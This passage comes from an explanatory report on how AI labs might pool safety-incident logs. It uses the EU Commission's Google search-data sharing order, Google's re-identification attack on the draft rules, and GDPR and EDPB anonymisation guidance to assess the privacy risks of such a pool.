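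- Before it deploys a model trained on the data, it tests whether the model repeats the records in a way that could expose users.
- It logs every access, with the person or system responsible.
- It deletes the data after 13 months.

The deletion rule partly addresses the risk that a model released next year may identify people in redacted text whom today's models can't. The rule works only if recipients delete every copy, so an independent auditor has to check. The auditor examines the recipient's controls before the recipient gets any data, again within six months, and then every year. The Commission can order extra audits if it suspects a breach.

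Audits are better at finding weak systems than at catching one curious employee. Suppose staff at a lab search a shared incident log 10,000 times a year, and five of those searches are attempts to look up a former partner. An auditor who checks 100 searches at random has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. Software that checks every search and flags those that return only one or two rows would have a much better chance of catching them.

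Desfontaines argues that the incentives also protect users, because a search engine that broke the rules would lose valuable data and the money it had spent on complying. The threat would probably be weaker for AI labs, because a lab expelled from a pool would still have its own logs and its products wouldn't depend on the pool.

A different design would keep the data in an environment that its owner hosts, so that recipients could run analyses without holding a copy. Respondents to the Commission's public consultation suggested this, but the Commission refused because its own experts had asked Google for test data on 11 February 2026 and couldn't use it until 8 April, partly because of problems with Google's cloud environment. At one point Google told the Commission that the environment had reached its maximum number of accounts. Google replied that it hadn't built the environment for privacy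 testing and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty. A neutral host for the labs' logs would avoid giving a competitor control over access, but it would also keep all three logs in one place, where a single theft could expose them all.

### How much risk may remain

The Commission doesn't expect the technical steps to remove all risk. They have to reduce it to what the Commission calls a residual level, and the contract and audits then have to make it insignificant, which is the legal standard. The risk is too high for the contract to rescue if an attacker could do any of the following:

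- pick a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of that person's searches with high certainty;
- pick a search at random and, with significant probability, name the person behind it with high certainty;
- put names to many users at once, with high certainty and without elaborate techniques.

The first part describes the attack on Governor Weld, and the second is close to what the Canadian broadcaster did with the drug-reaction database. The third would cover AI agents that work through a whole log. The wording sets no figure for "significant probability" or "high certainty", so two experts could apply the same test and reach different results.

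The test allows a few people to be identifiable, which differential privacy doesn't. Desfontaines says that a formal guarantee would have been largely incompatible with making the data useful, and that finding a few possibly identifiable records doesn't show a failure. The test is reasonable for a data set of ordinary searches, where most people have little to fear from exposure. It suits an incident log less well, because the most easily identified people there are often in the rarest and most serious categories.

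### Google's two-hour attack

In April 2026 Google told Politico that its security team took less than two hours to reverse-engineer the Commission's draft rules and link searches to named users, in some cases with sensitive details such as pregnancy. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a legal blog post that questions the claim, says the team used AI tools to simulate realistic attacks, particularly linkage attacks.

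The Commission disputes what the attack proved. It says Google tested the draft on a week of Irish searches over at least two months, with 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and large amounts of computing power, and without any of the security controls that the contract requires. It also says Google chose worst-case searches, and that none of its examples met any part of the three-part test. Desfontaines adds that Google mostly didn't check its matches or measure how certain they were.

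Google also found about 2,400 searches containing a name and an exact address in a week of European data, before the rare-word rule was applied. The Commission considers this very few for a data set of this size, and notes that some of the addresses may have been doctors' offices. A name in a search also usually belongs to someone other than the person searching.

The Commission's two outside experts ran their own tests, mainly of whether an attacker could work out which searches came from the same user. In one experiment, a language model proposed clusters of searches that might share a user, and the experts read the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible clusters. Many were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. In another, the attacker had to match searches on similar topics within a group of 1,000, and the success rate was as low as 10 per cent. The attacker did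 little better than guessing with searches on unrelated topics, which are the ones that build up a profile, as they did for Thelma Arnold.

Five clusters is a small number to rely on, even though they were the most sensitive. Google also found an error in the experts' report, which gave a 20 per cent success rate for very similar searches in groups of 5,000. The true figure was about 50 per cent. The Commission calls this a clerical mistake, because the 20 per cent figure was for groups of 50,000.

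Both sides have an interest in the result. Google would have to help its rivals, and it paid several people who took part in the public consultation. The Commission was defending its own rules. But Google's tests evidently had some merit, because after seeing them the Commission raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000, made the regions larger and removed the web addresses of advertisements. Google's claim therefore applies to the earlier draft. Hand-picked examples also can't show how often an attack on an ordinary user would succeed.

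### Can a contract anonymise data?

Google argues that access rules can't make up for imperfect anonymisation. It says that data aren't anonymous if someone could still identify users after the technical steps, and that a contract the users never signed then replaces their legal rights. It adds that the recipients are search engines with many of the same users, so they will inevitably combine the data with their own, and that neither Google nor the Commission could reliably detect this. Critics whose article the Portuguese law firm MLGTS summarised similarly argue that the Commission's need for contracts shows that it doubts the technical steps.

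The point about shared users applies even more strongly to AI labs. Each lab would recognise many of the people in a pooled log, and it would have a reason to look for them so it could remove dangerous users from its own service.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, takes a position between Google's and the Commission's. Its chair, Talus (2026), wrote in comments on the draft rules in May 2026 that technical measures should have a "prominent role", and that contracts can add to them in this case because a binding legal act imposes the contracts. Talus did not endorse the measures generally, and warned that they might not be easy to transfer to other cases or sufficient there.

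Academics at the Knight-Georgetown Institute are more optimistic. In *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), they expect the rules to be a useful model for other jurisdictions. The Board's caution is the better guide for incident logs, because no regulator has ordered AI labs to pool their records. A contract between three labs would have no binding act behind it, and no body like the Commission could order an extra audit.

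The Board repeated the point in July, in draft guidance for all kinds of data. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a ban in a contract doesn't count as a ban in law, because the parties can revise or ignore it. Contract terms should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable, and should only complement technical measures. The Board also tells data holders not to rely on a recipient's lack of motive, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

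Google challenged the order in the EU's court in Luxembourg on 29 September 2026. It objects to sharing people's search history "without sufficient anonymization", according to Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the order. The order stays in force unless the court does so. Google had to finish the data set by November and must set prices by January 2027. Desfontaines expects that competitors could receive data in early 2027. The Commission must review the measures within two years, and can reopen them sooner if new tests reveal a weakness.

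### The same rules on the example pool

Suppose the three labs applied Google's steps to the example pool. Unlinking would help Rita, the Portuguese user who posted about two refusals and a suspension. The attacker found her by looking for one account that fit all three facts, which would not be possible without account codes. About 44 rows match the refusal on 4 March, counting only Lab A's blocked replies in Portugal.

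Rita's suspension could still identify her. Lab A suspends about 74 accounts a day, of which one or two are in Portugal. If the log keeps the date, country and action taken, Rita's would be the only such row about 23 per cent of the time. When it is, the attacker could read her risk category. The log therefore seems to fail the first part of the Commission's test, unless 23 per cent is too low to be a "significant probability".

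The 1,000-user floor would close this gap, but at a high price. The pool has about 11,100 events a day, so even if each event came from a different account, few groups would be large enough:

| Group, on one day | Accounts, at most | Reaches 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs together | 11,111 | Yes |
| Lab A | 3,704 | Yes |
| Fraud, all labs | 3,333 | Yes |
| Fraud, Lab A | 1,111 | Only just |
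| Harassment, all labs | 889 | No |
| Brazil, all labs | 556 | No |
| Portugal, all labs | 222 | No |
| Biological misuse, all labs | 0.4 | No |

Google's rules require deleting a record if its country has fewer than 1,000 users that day. A country would need about 9 per cent of all the events in the pool to meet that threshold, so if events were spread evenly over 50 countries, every record would be deleted. The labs would have to drop the country column or release data less often. A bigger pool would lose fewer records. Anthropic alone banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and if 2 per cent of those were in Portugal, Portugal's 1,260 accounts would meet the threshold.

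Biological misuse wouldn't reach Google's floor of 1,000 accounts in any realistic pool. The 40 events came from only 16 accounts, and at that rate the category would take about 15 years to reach 1,000. Google doesn't use the words of a search to define the groups it counts, and the labs could leave out the risk category in the same way. The biological rows would then stay in the log, because they would be grouped with all of that day's events. But the Reykjavik biologist's colleague would probably still find exactly one biological row from Lab C on 19 March.

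People are harder to pick out in search data than in an incident log because nearly everyone uses a search engine. A search about fish viruses could come from any of thousands of people in the region, and knowing that someone searched on a given day reveals nothing. An incident log contains only people a lab has flagged, and an attacker often knows that the target is one of them.

Removing account codes also hides repeat offenders. In the earlier example, 500 fraud accounts produced 100,000 events. Without account codes, those rows would look the same as 100,000 people who each tripped the filter once. Desfontaines acknowledges that unlinking has a serious drawback for search engines too, but they can still learn a lot from single searches. A lab can't tell from single events whether it faces one organised group or many unrelated people.

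The short chains would restore a little of this. The two Brazilian rows from the first table, a blocked reply and a suspension less than three minutes later, could stay joined. Analysts would then see that someone persisted in one sitting, but not whether the same person returned the next morning.

The contract would also affect labs differently from search engines. A search engine can study Google's records in a closed environment and take away general lessons, such as which websites it has missed. A lab could study a new kind of scam in the same way and retrain its own filter to recognise it. But the ban on linking records would stop the lab from checking whether one of its own users is in the pool, which is what matters for enforcement. Labs that wanted to do both would need a closed environment for studying trends and a separate channel, closer to Lantern's, for reporting particular accounts.

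### When does the law treat a log as personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to logs that contain personal data, but not to anonymous ones. If it applies, the labs need a legal basis for sharing the log, and people have rights over their records. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, data are personal if the holder or anybody else could identify someone by means that are reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

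Under the Board's draft guidance, a person can be identified even without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A lab does this when it uses a code to block an account. A pseudonym that an advertising company uses to follow someone across several websites also counts as identification under the guidance, and the labs would create something very similar if they gave each user the same code in all three logs.

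The same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another, as the EU's highest court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the Board could trace. The court held that coded data aren't automatically personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But it also held that the duty to tell people where their data will go depends on whether the data are personal for the organisation collecting them, at the time of collection. A lab would therefore have to tell its users about the pool even if nobody at the other labs could identify them.

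In the example pool, Lab A's rows are personal data for Lab A, which knows whose account is behind each code. To treat the rows as anonymous, Lab B would have to show that it couldn't realistically identify the users, and the attack on Rita suggests that it often could. Even if it couldn't, the rows would be personal data for Lab B under the Board's guidance if it were reasonably likely to pass them to somebody who could. If the labs hired a neutral company to run the pool, the data would be personal for that company too, even if it couldn't identify the users itself, because it would be working for organisations that can.

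The guidance proposes three questions for anyone who thinks a data set is anonymous:

- Does any person have a unique combination of values?
- Could someone match the records to other data about the same people?
- Could someone infer something specific and meaningful about one person from the data?

If the answer to all three is no, the holder can safely treat the data as anonymous. If any answer is yes, the data may still be anonymous, but the holder should look more closely at who could get it and what they know. For the example pool, all three answers would be yes. The guidance also treats a mixed data set as personal throughout unless the holder handles the parts separately. The biologist's row could therefore bring all 1,000,000 events under the law, so the labs would have reason to split off the rare categories before sharing anything.

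In one of the Board's worked examples, a research institute holds a table of patients by sex, year of birth, broad postcode and diagnosis. Someone who knew a patient's other details and knew that the patient was in the table could sometimes learn the diagnosis. The institute concludes that the risk is negligible because nobody likely to get the table would know who is in it. Incident logs are a harder case because flagged users reveal that they are in a lab's log when they complain publicly about a ban.

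The legal answer can also change. The Board notes that AI agents are likely to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, so data that count as anonymous now may become personal later, and it advises holders to reassess them periodically. The guidance isn't final. The Board took comments on it until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

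The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments, would also change the GDPR's definition of personal data. The change would write much of the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* into the regulation, which could make it easier for a lab to treat another lab's coded records as anonymous. It was still a proposal in July 2026, when *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), a paper from the privacy think tank CIPL, described the GDPR benchmark as "in motion".

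Incident logs, unlike most search data, may also fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts data about criminal convictions and offences. Only an official authority may control the processing of such data, unless EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Labelling a row "fraud" comes close to accusing someone of a crime. In 2019 the EU's highest court held, in a case about search results, that the restriction covers information about criminal proceedings even when the person wasn't found guilty. A classifier's flag isn't a criminal proceeding, so it is less clear whether the restriction covers a private company's suspicion. If it does, labs would need a specific legal basis in each country to share a list of suspected fraudsters, but not to share counts that really are anonymous.

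The US law that protects companies when they share cyber-threat data is much looser. Before sharing, a company has to remove information that it knows is personal and that isn't directly related to the threat, so an attacker's email address can stay. The company doesn't have to consider whether a recipient could identify someone from the remaining details, which is the main question in Europe. A log that met the American rule could therefore still be personal data in the EU. The American law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.
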